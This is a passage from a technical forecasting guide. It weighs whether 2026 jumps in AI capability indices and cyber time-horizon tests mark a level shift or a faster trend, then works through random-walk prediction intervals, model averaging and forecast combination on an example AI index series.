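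Claude Mythos 5 followed in June and scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. This gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks almost exactly matches the old slope. Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted up by the size of the Mythos Preview jump and that growth had then continued at its earlier rate. In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old trend, with a score of 162.1. This was the highest score so far, but Anthropic left the model out of the slope ratio because its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. The company saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

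Epoch's public index allows a partly independent check. It does not list Mythos Preview, but it includes Claude Fable 5, the generally released version of Mythos 5. On Epoch's scale, a line through Anthropic's record models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 rises by 14.0 points a year. The next table shows how far later models are above the pre-jump line on each scale. The AECI values from Opus 4.8 onward are approximate because Anthropic re-estimates all scores for each system card.

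| Model | Release or announcement in 2026 | Points above the old line, AECI | Points above the old line, Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 5.8 | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | About 1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 9 June | About 6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | About 5 | 2.0 |

Up to June, the Mythos models are well above the old line on both scales and the two Opus models are close to it, so the jump on Anthropic's index was not just a product of its internal benchmarks. The scales differ more on Opus 5. On Epoch's scale, models in the fitted period typically lie about 1.3 points from the line, so Opus 5's gap of 2.0 is not unusual.

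Model size is a likely reason for the difference between the two groups. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the AI commentator Zvi argued that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could use its extra size, and that Opus 4.7 showed the old trend continuing. He also thought Anthropic had probably waited longer before evaluating Mythos Preview, which would make it look more advanced for its date. If size explains the difference, a series that contains both groups will jump when the first large model arrives. The gain will last as long as the company keeps releasing large models, but it gives no reason to expect faster growth afterwards.

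A forecaster therefore has to decide which series to forecast. The series of Opus models alone had no clear jump before July, but the series of Anthropic's best model jumped in April, and the full gain still held in June. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models that Anthropic released on 1 September, the newest AECI score was also right on the trend of the Mythos models.

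The jump was much smaller when measured by the best model from any developer. When Fable 5 came out, it was only 0.5 points above Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models. Opus 4.6 had been 2.2 points below that line, so on the public index most of Anthropic's jump brought it level with its competitors.

### How far the next observation should move the odds

The likelihood of a score under each reading depends on its distance from that reading's forecast. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the likelihood is proportional to

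exp(−(score − forecast)²/(2s²))

The new odds between two readings are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is one reading's likelihood divided by the other's. The table below applies this to Mythos 5's score of 161.3. It starts from Mythos Preview's score of 158.9 and the old slope of 13.6 points a year, and gives each reading a prior probability of 25%. The two noise levels are invented, though the smaller is close to the uncertainty Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.

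| Reading of the April jump | Forecast for 9 June | Likelihood relative to a level shift (noise of 2 points) | Probability (noise of 2 points) | Probability (noise of 4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement outlier, or a shock that has faded completely | 155.5 | 0.01 | 1% | 12% |
| Fading shock with half left | 158.4 | 0.34 | 18% | 26% |
| Level shift | 161.3 | 1 | 54% | 34% |
| Level shift with doubled slope | 163.6 | 0.51 | 27% | 29% |

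With noise of two points, the new score multiplies the odds of a level shift over an outlier by about 70. It only doubles the odds of a level shift over a doubled slope, even though it matches the level-shift forecast almost perfectly. With noise of four points, the score does little to distinguish between any of the explanations.

The calculation also treats Mythos Preview's score as exact. If its true level was two points below that score, the gain from there to Mythos 5 would have been 4.4 points in nine weeks, close to the 4.7 points that a doubled slope predicts. Anthropic called the result inconsistent with compounding acceleration, but one more score is too little evidence for that conclusion.

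Waiting helps most with judging whether the slope has changed. The forecasts for a level shift and a doubled slope move apart by 13.6 points a year. With noise of two points, a score exactly on one forecast favours it over the other by 20 to 1 once they are 4.9 points apart, which happens a little over four months after the jump. Opus 5 came out three and a half months after Mythos Preview, and its score favours a level shift over a doubled slope by about 17 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower, because Opus 5 belongs to a different group of models, which could also explain a low score.

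A shock that shrinks by only a tenth every six months will look like a level shift for years, but mistaking it for one makes little difference to a forecast one or two years ahead.

### Two models above the trend in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced the same problem with 80% time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied growth per year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

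Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came in well above both trends. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI did not estimate a new doubling time. It said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

AISI's tests could not measure how large the jump was. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. When a model passes nearly every task, the results give a lower bound on its time horizon but almost no upper bound. AISI had also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

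AISI left out each earlier model in turn and obtained doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determined the old trend. This check does not show whether later models will return to that trend, and it does not detect errors that all the models share.

An error in scoring one model is unlikely to explain the jump, because two models from different developers scored high. But both took the same six long tasks, so a problem with those tasks could have affected both scores. Separate tests gave some support for a real gain. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack. But on METR's broader software tasks, AISI found that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0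 months. The jump may therefore have been larger in cybersecurity than in software work generally.

A forecaster who needs a number from these results could keep the growth rate of 4.7 months and make two forecasts, one from the old trend line and one from the new level. Calculating a new rate from two scores at the limit of the test would give false precision.

### Evidence from outside the series

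Knowing what caused a jump can help a forecaster judge whether it is a level shift or a slope change before any new score arrives. A single discovery or a larger model suggests a level shift, while a process whose results speed it up, such as AI systems improving AI research, suggests a slope change. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's gains to human research done without much help from AI, and regards its interviews with the people behind those gains as its most direct evidence. External reviewers received more detail, but the company has not published it because the research is sensitive, so the public cannot check the claim.

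Anthropic's staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. The company estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Several early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own turned out to be exaggerated. These findings weigh against a self-reinforcing speed-up in April, but they concern earlier models and the first weeks of use, and later models could have a larger effect.

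Checking whether other developers replicate a jump helps separate one company's advance from an industry-wide change. Two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line on the public index. The leading models released in July were about two points below the line, which does not fit a general acceleration.

Results on other tests can show whether a jump depends on the choice of benchmarks. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. Anthropic reports that METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

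For the worked series, the outside evidence so far is a trend line that Epoch AI fitted before it had a score for Astra. The line is at 165.3 on 3 September 2026, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record model. Astra's 167 is well inside that range, so it gives little reason to expect either a fall back or a faster rate.

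## Setting the width of the forecast range

A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times out of ten, but in practice such ranges tend to be too narrow. One reason, given in *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), is that models often forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data. A range around a fitted trend line also treats each deviation from the line as independent of the one before, so it leaves out most of the error if shocks last.

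### How error grows with lead time

When a forecaster knows the true trend line and deviations from it are independent, the typical error is the same one period ahead as ten periods ahead. In a random walk, shocks accumulate. If each shock has variance σ², τ of them have a combined variance of τσ², so the range widens with the square root of the lead time τ.

*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a set of university teaching notes, simulates a random walk and a series that fluctuates around a trend line, both with shocks that have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% range around the trend line is ±3.9 at every lead time, while the range for the random walk widens from ±3.9 one period ahead to ±12.4 ten periods ahead. According to the notes, most economists find the constant range too optimistic in practice.

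A real forecaster has to estimate the line, which adds some error. Clements and Hendry give the variance of the trend line's forecast error, when the trend line is the true model, as approximately

σ²(1 + 4/n + 12τ/n² + 12τ²/n³)

for n observations. With 20 observations and a lead time of ten periods, this is only 1.65σ². The corresponding formula for a random walk, τσ²(1 + τ/n), gives 15σ².

Regression software uses the trend-line formula whether or not shocks fade. If the series is a random walk, the residuals understate how far it can wander, and the reported standard error of the slope is far too small. The next table shows the effect on forecasts from 20 observations of a random walk, with errors measured in multiples of a typical shock. The figures in the last column are rough calculations.

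| Lead time in periods | Typical error reported by the trend line | Actual typical error | Outcomes inside the "90%" range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | About 80% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | About 60% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.4 | About 45% |

The random walk makes the opposite mistake if shocks fade, because it adds up shocks that would have disappeared. Clements and Hendry tried both models on British national income from 1870 to 1993, forecasting 25 to 100 years ahead. The trend line's ranges were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. A forecaster who does not know which model is right therefore has to choose between these risks, and evidence from other series can help with that choice.

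### A formula for the random walk's range

Farmer and Lafond derived the range for a random walk with drift when the forecaster has only a few past steps. The forecast is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m steps. Its error has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next τ shocks

Let K be the standard deviation of one shock. The second part has a variance of τK², as before. The estimated drift is an average of m steps, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add:

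expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the accumulated effect of future shocks, which would remain even with an endless record. The second comes from not knowing the drift, and it matters more at long lead times and in short records. The two terms are equal when the number of periods ahead equals the number of past steps in the record.

In practice K is unknown too. The forecaster estimates it from the spread of the same m steps, and a small sample can make a volatile series look calm. Dividing the error by the estimate K̂ therefore produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution would. The ratio of the error to K̂√(τ + τ²/m) follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and its average square is (m − 1)/(m − 3). This gives Farmer and Lafond's formula:

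average of (error/K̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The extra factor is 2 for five steps, 1.5 for seven and 1.12 for twenty. With three steps or fewer the average is infinite. To set a 90% range, the forecaster uses the t distribution directly:

latest value + τ × average step ± t × K̂√(τ + τ²/m)

Here t is 2.13 for five steps and 1.94 for seven, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. The range should not also include the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the t value already allows for the uncertainty in K.

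### When one step resembles the next

The formula assumes that steps are independent. Farmer and Lafond saw signs that they were not in technology data, where a large step tended to precede another large one. They allowed for this by letting a share θ of each shock v appear again in the next step:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

This θ adds to a shock, whereas the θ in Campbell and Mankiw's example reversed part of it. If θ is 0.5, a shock of six points eventually raises the series by nine. The correction replaces τ + τ²/m in the formula with A\*/(1 + θ²), where

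A\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler correction for long records and lead times, which multiplies the squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's data, the squared error is 1.9 times as large and the range is about 38% wider.

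### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and DNA sequencing. At each possible past date, they estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five steps and forecast every later year in the record. This produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times up to 20 years.

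To compare errors across technologies, they divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time of the forecast. They gave each technology its own drift and volatility but assumed that all of them followed the same kind of random process. Pooling 53 records gave them thousands of errors with which to test the formula for the forecast range, which a single record of 15 points can hardly do. It also gave them a value of θ that no single short record could provide. Pooling doesn't change the central forecast for each technology.

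The errors grew with lead time almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the version with independent steps underestimated the average squared error by about a factor of two. With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the errors at nearly all lead times, and their distribution was close to Student's t. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the overall size of the errors, so that match is partly a result of their choice. The match across 20 lead times is better evidence, since a single parameter could easily have failed to produce it.

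The value of θ is doubtful. When Farmer and Lafond estimated it separately for each technology, the weighted average was only 0.25. The formula no longer fitted the errors with that value, so some of the excess error may have another cause, such as occasional changes in trend. Using θ to improve the central forecast reduced errors by only a few percent. Many of the costs were also yearly averages, which can make neighbouring steps look alike even in a pure random walk. The result is better evidence for wide ranges than for expecting a jump to keep growing.

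The 6,391 forecasts are not fully independent, because their windows overlap and long records supply far more forecasts than short ones. Milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of them. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating many artificial datasets with the same structure. They also found similar results when they gave each technology equal weight.

The random walk's advantage over the trend line at short lead times is clearest in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used trend lines to forecast the costs of 62 technologies. Their solar electricity forecast drops sharply in its first year because costs had recently risen above the trend line and the method assumed they would return to it at once. They considered starting from the latest value instead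 but preferred the trend line, partly because its errors were more stable.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast, which started from 2013 prices, gave a probability of about 5% that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had been falling by about 10% a year. The same formula would give only about 1% if it treated yearly price changes as independent, so correcting for dependence between them matters most for unlikely outcomes.

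### Time or cumulative production

A more informative model could give a narrower range. Lafond and colleagues tested this by comparing two models on 51 technologies. Moore's law, in the general form they use, predicts that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, while Wright's law predicts that they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Lafond and colleagues used actual figures for future production when forecasting with Wright's law, but the forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Cumulative production usually grew at a steady exponential rate, so it added little information beyond the date. Wright's law can improve on Moore's law only when production growth varies a lot, and forecasting for a particular date then also requires a production forecast.

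For AI, training compute could replace cumulative production. A model based on compute would matter most if compute growth slowed, because it would then predict slower progress while a time trend would not. But the public data are too sparse to estimate such a model well. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compiled evidence on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The sample had no compute figures for closed models released in 2026.

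### Ranges for the worked series

The seven half-yearly steps in the ECI series average 5.89 points, with a standard deviation of 3.84. A forecast for September 2027 is two steps ahead, so τ + τ²/m is 2 + 4/7, or 2.57. Multiplying 3.84 by the square root of 2.57 gives 6.16, and multiplying that by the t value of 1.94 gives a half-width of 12.0. The forecast is 178.8, with a 90% range from 166.8 to 190.7.

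The last five steps average 8.02 points, with a standard deviation of 1.43. The same calculation gives 183.0, with a range from 177.9 to 188.2. This range is less than half as wide, although it is based on less data.

Leaving out the first two steps, which were slow, narrows the forecast range because about 90% of the variation around the seven-step average comes from the difference between those two steps and the last five. Using all seven steps assumes that this difference is ordinary volatility that could recur in any half-year, while using only the last five assumes that it was a single change that is now over. Having fewer steps also widens the range somewhat, by raising the t value and making the drift less certain, but the fall in volatility has a much larger effect.

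Fitted lines give different widths again. The table shows how many points a 90% range extends on either side of each central forecast. The range for the line with a bend is calculated as if the break date were known.

| Model | Six months ahead | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, all seven steps | ±8.0 | ±12.0 | ±18.7 | ±36.8 |
| Random walk, last five steps | ±3.3 | ±5.1 | ±8.2 | ±16.7 |
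| Straight line | ±9.4 | ±10.0 | ±11.6 | ±17.3 |
| Line with a bend in March 2024 | ±2.5 | ±2.8 | ±3.5 | ±5.7 |

At six months, the straight line has the widest range, because it misses the bend and so has large residuals. By five years, its range is less than half as wide as that of the random walk with all seven steps. The bent line's range is the least believable, because it implies that a forecaster with eight data points can predict the ECI in 2031 to within about four months of progress.

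The narrow ranges are based on the assumptions that the rate really changed in 2024 and will not change again. If growth returned to its rate before the break, the index would reach 168.1 by September 2027, well below the range from the last five steps but inside the one from all seven. If growth sped up again by as much as it did in 2024, the index would reach 198, above both ranges.

Farmer and Lafond's results give some support for using all seven steps. In their data, errors kept shrinking as the window grew from 4 steps to 16, which suggests that growth rates were mostly stable. But this pattern is an average over many technologies, and the evidence for a break in AI progress is fairly strong. The last five steps probably give the better estimate of the growth rate, but they probably understate its volatility.

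A forecaster can check that volatility against the 53 pooled technologies, in which faster progress came with larger shocks. The standard deviation of a yearly step was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale. For geothermal electricity, one of the steadiest, the standard deviation was about 0.45 times the yearly rate. In the worked series, this ratio is 0.46 with all seven steps but only 0.13 with the last five, which would make recent AI progress steadier than any of the 53 technologies.

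An index that combines many benchmarks and companies may well be smoother than the price of one product, but five steps are too few to establish such low volatility. Keeping the recent growth rate but using geothermal electricity's ratio would widen the one-year range to about 169 to 197. A forecaster can also mix the forecast based on all seven steps with the one based on the last five.

### What the formula leaves out for AI

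For March 2027, the random walk with all seven steps gives a range from 164.9 to 180.9 and about a 10% chance of a value below the present record. A frontier series cannot fall unless Epoch AI revises its scores, so a forecaster should cut the range off at 167 and count the probability below it as the chance that no new model beats the record. The resulting distribution is lopsided, with some chance of no change and a long upper tail.

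Measurement error causes a different problem. It behaves like a shock that fades, but the formula includes it in K and accumulates it as if it lasted. Suppose each score has an independent error with a variance of 1. With seven past steps and a lead time of ten, the formula attributes about 49 units of squared forecast error to this noise, when the true figure is about 9.

Noise makes θ negative, but the estimate from the pooled technologies was positive. If 38% of each shock reverses in the next step, as in the earlier example with a gain of 0.62, the one-year range for all seven steps shrinks from ±12.0 to about ±9.9. With Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63, it grows to about ±14.3. The worked series is too short to show which correction is right, so a forecaster should be wary of applying their value to AI.

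The formula also has no term for a future change in the growth rate, which Clements and Hendry consider one of the main causes of forecast failure. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks either, but their test included technologies whose trends had changed, so the observed errors reflect breaks of the size and frequency in that sample. The ECI has probably had one large break in three and a half years. If breaks are more common in AI than in those technologies, even the corrected range will be too narrow.

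AI may not resemble those technologies. Farmer and Lafond chose only technologies that had improved, which excluded cases such as nuclear power. Lafond and colleagues warn that their own dataset, drawn from published experience curves, probably has a strong sample bias. The fastest improvement in the pool was in DNA sequencing, where costs fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A METR time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so the pooled link between speed and volatility is weak evidence about how volatile its growth will be.

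Pooling AI series with each other would avoid some of these differences but would supply much less independent evidence than pooling series from separate technologies. The ECI, METR's time horizons and individual benchmarks often measure the same models, so one unusually strong release can produce a jump in all of them. The series also cover different parts of the field. Costa's audit found no METR time horizon for any of its 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters are public.

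## Averaging forecasts from several models

For September 2027, the straight trend line forecasts an ECI of 175.9, the random walk with drift 178.8 and the joined lines 181.9. The forecasts differ because the models make different assumptions about whether shocks last and whether growth sped up in 2024, and eight data points are too few to tell which assumptions are right. A forecaster who picks one model reports a range that is valid only if that model is right. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that this typically understates the uncertainty because it ignores the evidence for the other models. He cites research on whether the death penalty deters murder, where the estimates ranged from 64 lives lost to 21 lives saved per execution, depending on the model.

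Averaging keeps several models, gives each a weight and combines their forecasts. The difficulty is in choosing the weights.

### Ways to choose the weights

The simplest method is to weight the models equally, which gives a forecast of 178.9 for September 2027. Other methods give more weight to models that fit or forecast better. *Forecast Averaging*, a guide to the statistics package EViews, lists eight methods, including the median, weights based on squared forecast errors, and weights based on information criteria such as the BIC.

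BIC weights use the formula

weight of model i = exp(−BIC_i/2) / sum of exp(−BIC_j/2) over all models

A model whose BIC is better by 2 gets 2.7 times the weight of the other model, and one whose BIC is better by 10 gets 148 times the weight.

BIC weights approximate the posterior weights that a Bayesian forecaster would calculate if all the models had the same prior probability. To calculate posterior weights, the forecaster multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model assigned to the observed data, averaged over the possible values of its parameters, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

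The forecaster also has to choose priors for the parameters inside each model. For example, doubling the range of slope changes allowed in the joined-lines model can halve that model's weight, because more of the prior then covers changes that fit the data badly. Steel notes that the weights remain sensitive to these priors even in large samples, so a forecaster should state the priors and try others.

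Weights can also come from past forecast errors. In a small trial on the worked series, each model forecast half a year ahead from March 2025, September 2025 and March 2026, using only the values up to each date. The random walk was too low by 3.1, 3.1 and 3.8 points, and the straight line by 5.1, 5.1 and 6.1. The joined lines were too high by 1.4 and 0.2 points, then too low by 1.4. Weighting the models in inverse proportion to their average squared error gives the joined lines most of the weight.

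| Weighting | Straight line | Random walk | Joined lines | Forecast for September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 178.9 |
| Past squared errors | 4% | 10% | 86% | 181.4 |
| BIC, two lines only | 0.005% | – | 99.995% | 181.9 |
| AICc, two lines only | 87% | – | 13% | 176.7 |

The last two rows leave out the random walk because its BIC comes from seven changes, while the BIC of a fitted line comes from eight levels. Information criteria are comparable only when the models predict the same observations.

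Past errors add less evidence than they seem to. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) reviews proofs that choosing the model with the smallest past errors works like an information criterion in large samples. This method behaves like the AIC if the trial covers a fixed share of the record, and like the BIC if the trial covers nearly all of it. The trial above also benefits from hindsight, since the joined lines are on the list only because later scores made the bend obvious.

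### Why eight points do not justify the BIC weights

The BIC implies odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the joined lines over the straight line. Even a forecaster who gave a break only a 1% chance beforehand would then give it a 99.5% chance.

But changes in how the forecaster prepares the series reduce this confidence quickly:

| Version of the series | BIC advantage of the joined lines | Their weight against the straight line |
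|---|---|---|
| Worked series | 20 | 99.995% |
| Starting in September 2023 | 9 | 98.9% |
| Starting in September 2023, read on the first of the month | Below 4 | Below 88% |

In the last version, the prior matters again. If the joined lines have a BIC advantage of 4 and the prior probability of a break is 20%, they get 65% of the weight.

The formula turns small differences in fit into very large differences in weight, and it assumes a large sample. The AICc, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily in small samples, gives 87% of the weight to the straight line.

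The weights also compare only the models on the list. The BIC result shows that two joined lines fit much better than one straight line, but not that either model will hold until 2027. The outside evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is a better reason than the BIC weight to favour the joined lines.

### Averaging when persistence is uncertain

*Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root* (Hansen, 2010) averages two versions of one regression to deal with uncertainty about whether shocks fade or last. The unrestricted version estimates persistence and a trend line, and the restricted version fixes persistence at 1, which makes it a random walk with drift.

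The weight w on the unrestricted version depends on how much better it fits:

F = n × (restricted error variance − unrestricted error variance) / unrestricted error variance

Here n is the number of observations. The best weight minimises the sum of two costs:

(1 − w)²F + 4w

The first term is the loss of fit from relying on the random walk. The second is a penalty for the two extra coefficients in the unrestricted model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

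w = 1 − 2/F

If F is 2 or less, the forecaster uses only the random walk. The unrestricted model gets 50% of the weight at F = 4 and 80% at F = 10. With the same penalty, a rule that selects a single model would switch from the random walk to the unrestricted model at F = 4, so a tiny change in the data could change the whole forecast.

Hansen compared this average with its alternatives in theory and in simulations with 50 and 200 observations, forecasting one period ahead. The average had a smaller error than the unrestricted model at every level of persistence he tried. Pretesting with the Dickey–Fuller test did well only when persistence was very close to 1, and was often much worse than the unrestricted model when persistence was moderately high. Diebold and Kilian had viewed pretesting more favourably, but Hansen argues that they looked mainly at persistence very close to 1 or far below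 it, where pretesting works well. They also studied long lead times, which Hansen did not.

Hansen's large-sample theory also implies that a random walk fits the true pattern better than the unrestricted model, even when there is no unit root, as long as persistence is above 1 − 8.5/n, where n is the number of observations. This threshold is 0.83 for 50 observations and would be about 0.58 for 20, although the approximation is rough for so short a series.

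The gains apply only to the error that comes from estimating the model. When the true process is a random walk, this error is about 7.3σ²/n for the unrestricted model and σ²/n for the random walk, where σ² is the variance of one shock. No method can predict the next shock, which adds σ² to both errors. With 50 observations, the total squared error one period ahead is therefore roughly 1.15σ² for the unrestricted model and 1.02σ² for the random walk. Hansen also reports that averaging reduces estimation error by 15% at a persistence that corresponds to 0.6 with 50 observations, but this lowers the total squared error by only about 1%.

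Kejriwal and Yu (2021), in *Generalized forecast averaging in autoregressions with a near unit root*, improved how the method estimates the trend line. They also averaged over the number of earlier changes in the regression, as Hansen had proposed. They tested eight methods on 123 monthly US economic series, using windows of 119 months to forecast each month from 1970 to 2018. Their full average was the most accurate method for 54% of the series and beat pretesting for 94%. For more than 90% of the series, the best method used some form of averaging.

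The margins were small, however. On eight major series, their average reduced squared error by 4% to 8% compared with an unrestricted model. For industrial production, pretesting did almost as well, reducing the error by 3.9% compared with 4.0% for the average.

A forecaster of AI progress usually needs to look more than one period ahead. *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends* (2023) shows that when a series may have a unit root, Hansen's weights, which are chosen to fit past data best, do not necessarily give the best forecast at any lead time. The paper instead chooses the weight that would have given the smallest total squared error in past forecasts at the lead time of interest. This method works with or without a unit root, and tests on monthly US data favoured it at lead times from one month to a year. However, it needs a long record of past forecasts,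 and an AI series allows only a few.

Hansen's formula gives F = 41 for the worked series and puts 95% of the weight on the unrestricted model, so the forecast is 182.5. The Dickey–Fuller test selected the random walk from the same regression. The results differ because F also measures how much the trend term improves the fit, so the flat start is evidence against a constant average step. With seven changes and three coefficients, the unrestricted model fits closely whatever process produced the data, so the 95% weight is no more trustworthy than the BIC weights.

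For very long lead times, Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, average over many possible kinds of persistence instead of two models. They forecast average growth in eight US series for periods of up to 75 years:

1. They reduce the record of growth rates to its average and 12 measures of its slow movements, because quick ups and downs reveal little about the long run.
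2. They describe persistence with a flexible model that includes growth rates with slow mean reversion and growth rates that drift permanently.
3. They average the forecasts from these possibilities, using prior probabilities and the data.
4. They widen the resulting range until it has the stated coverage for every kind of persistence in the model.

The last step matters because a Bayesian 90% range contains the outcome 90% of the time only on average across the prior. It can contain the outcome much less often if the true persistence had a low probability under the prior. The series in the worked example has only seven growth rates, too few for the 12 measures, but a forecaster can still check how a range performs under each model separately.

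### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Hansen ends his paper by noting that equal weights often forecast better than weights estimated from the data, as Stock and Watson had found with economic series. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle, because estimated weights should in principle make better use of the data.

The explanation is that estimating the weights adds error of its own. Take two unbiased forecasts with errors e₁ and e₂, and give the first a weight w. The combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, and its average square is

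V + (w − w\*)²D

w\* is the best possible weight, V is the squared error at that weight, and D is the variance of e₁ − e₂. If the forecaster estimates w from n past errors that are independent over time and normally distributed, the second term averages V/(n − 2). With equal weights it is (0.5 − w\*)²D, however short the record is.

Suppose the second forecast's squared error is 20% larger than the first's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the first forecast is 72%, but using equal weights instead increases the squared error by only 2.3%. A forecaster would need about 45 past errors before estimated weights did better than equal weights. If the second forecast's squared error is 50% larger, the best weight on the first is 96% and about 11 past errors are enough, but the worked series provided only three.

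For any dataset, the squared error of a simple mean is also never larger than the average squared error of the forecasts in it. In the small trial on the worked series, the equal-weight mean had an average squared error of 8.8, while the squared errors of the three models averaged 14.0. Using the mean protects against choosing the worst model, but the best model may still be more accurate.

Combinations have also done well in forecasting competitions. In the M4 competition of 2018, Makridakis and colleagues compared methods on 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations. The second-place method used estimated weights, but it learned them from a very large collection of series, and a forecaster with a single AI series has no comparable data.

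### When averaging does harm

In the same trial, including poor models made the average less accurate. The joined lines had an average squared error of 1.3, compared with 8.8 for the equal-weight mean. Averaging cancels errors only if some models are too high when others are too low. The random walk and the straight line were too low every time, so averaging them with the joined lines pulled good forecasts down.

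A poor model distorts the average most at long lead times. If the forecaster adds a model with two unit roots, in which the growth rate itself is a random walk, that model continues the latest step of 9.1 points indefinitely. The equal-weight mean then rises from 178.9 to 180.4 for September 2027, and from 232 to 238 for September 2031. This is consistent with the simulations in *Forecasting unstable processes*. One very large step can make such a model's forecasts badly wrong.

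Another problem is that equal weights count an assumption twice when two models share it. The straight line and the random walk both assume that growth did not change in 2024, so the three-model mean gives that assumption two-thirds of the weight, although nothing in the evidence supports favoring it two to one. The two models' forecasts for 2031 are almost identical, at 225.9.

A forecaster can avoid this by building the list from the questions in dispute, with one model for each combination of answers:

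| | Shocks fade | Shocks last |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate constant since 2023 | Straight line: 175.9 | Random walk, all seven steps: 178.8 |
| Growth rate changed in 2024 | Joined lines: 181.9 | Random walk, last five steps: 183.0 |

Equal weights on these four models give a forecast of 179.9. In the table, changing the answer about growth moves the forecast by four to six points, while changing the answer about shocks moves it by one to three. A forecaster who thinks, based on evidence from outside the series, that there is an 80% chance of a change in 2024 could put 40% on each model in the bottom row and 10% on each in the top row, which would give 181.4.

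### Combining whole distributions

Averaging the models' central forecasts gives a single number without a range. To get a range, the forecaster combines the models' full probability distributions. If three models have equal weights, the combined probability that the ECI will be below 170 is the average of their three probabilities. A simulation does the same thing by many times picking a model at random according to the weights and drawing an outcome from it.

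The variance of the combined distribution has two parts:

combined variance = average variance within the models + variance of their central forecasts

The second part of the combined variance comes from differences between the models' forecasts, which a range from any single model leaves out. For the three original models, these differences make up about 15% of the variance one year ahead and 25% five years ahead.

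| Forecast for September 2027 | Centre | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 175.9 | 165.9 to 185.9 |
| Random walk, all seven steps | 178.8 | 166.8 to 190.7 |
| Joined lines | 181.9 | 179.1 to 184.7 |
| Average of the three ranges' endpoints | 178.9 | 170.6 to 187.1 |
| Three distributions combined | 178.9 | 168 to 187 |
| Four distributions combined | 179.9 | 169 to 188 |

Averaging the endpoints gives too narrow a range because it ignores the disagreement between models. The combined range is more than three times as wide as the joined lines' range. It is still narrower than the random walk's because the joined lines put all their probability near the centre. The joined lines' range is probably too narrow, so the combined range may be as well. A more cautious forecaster can follow Müller and Watson's principle and report a range with at least 90% coverage under every model. The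 range from 165.9 to 190.7 does this for the first three models.

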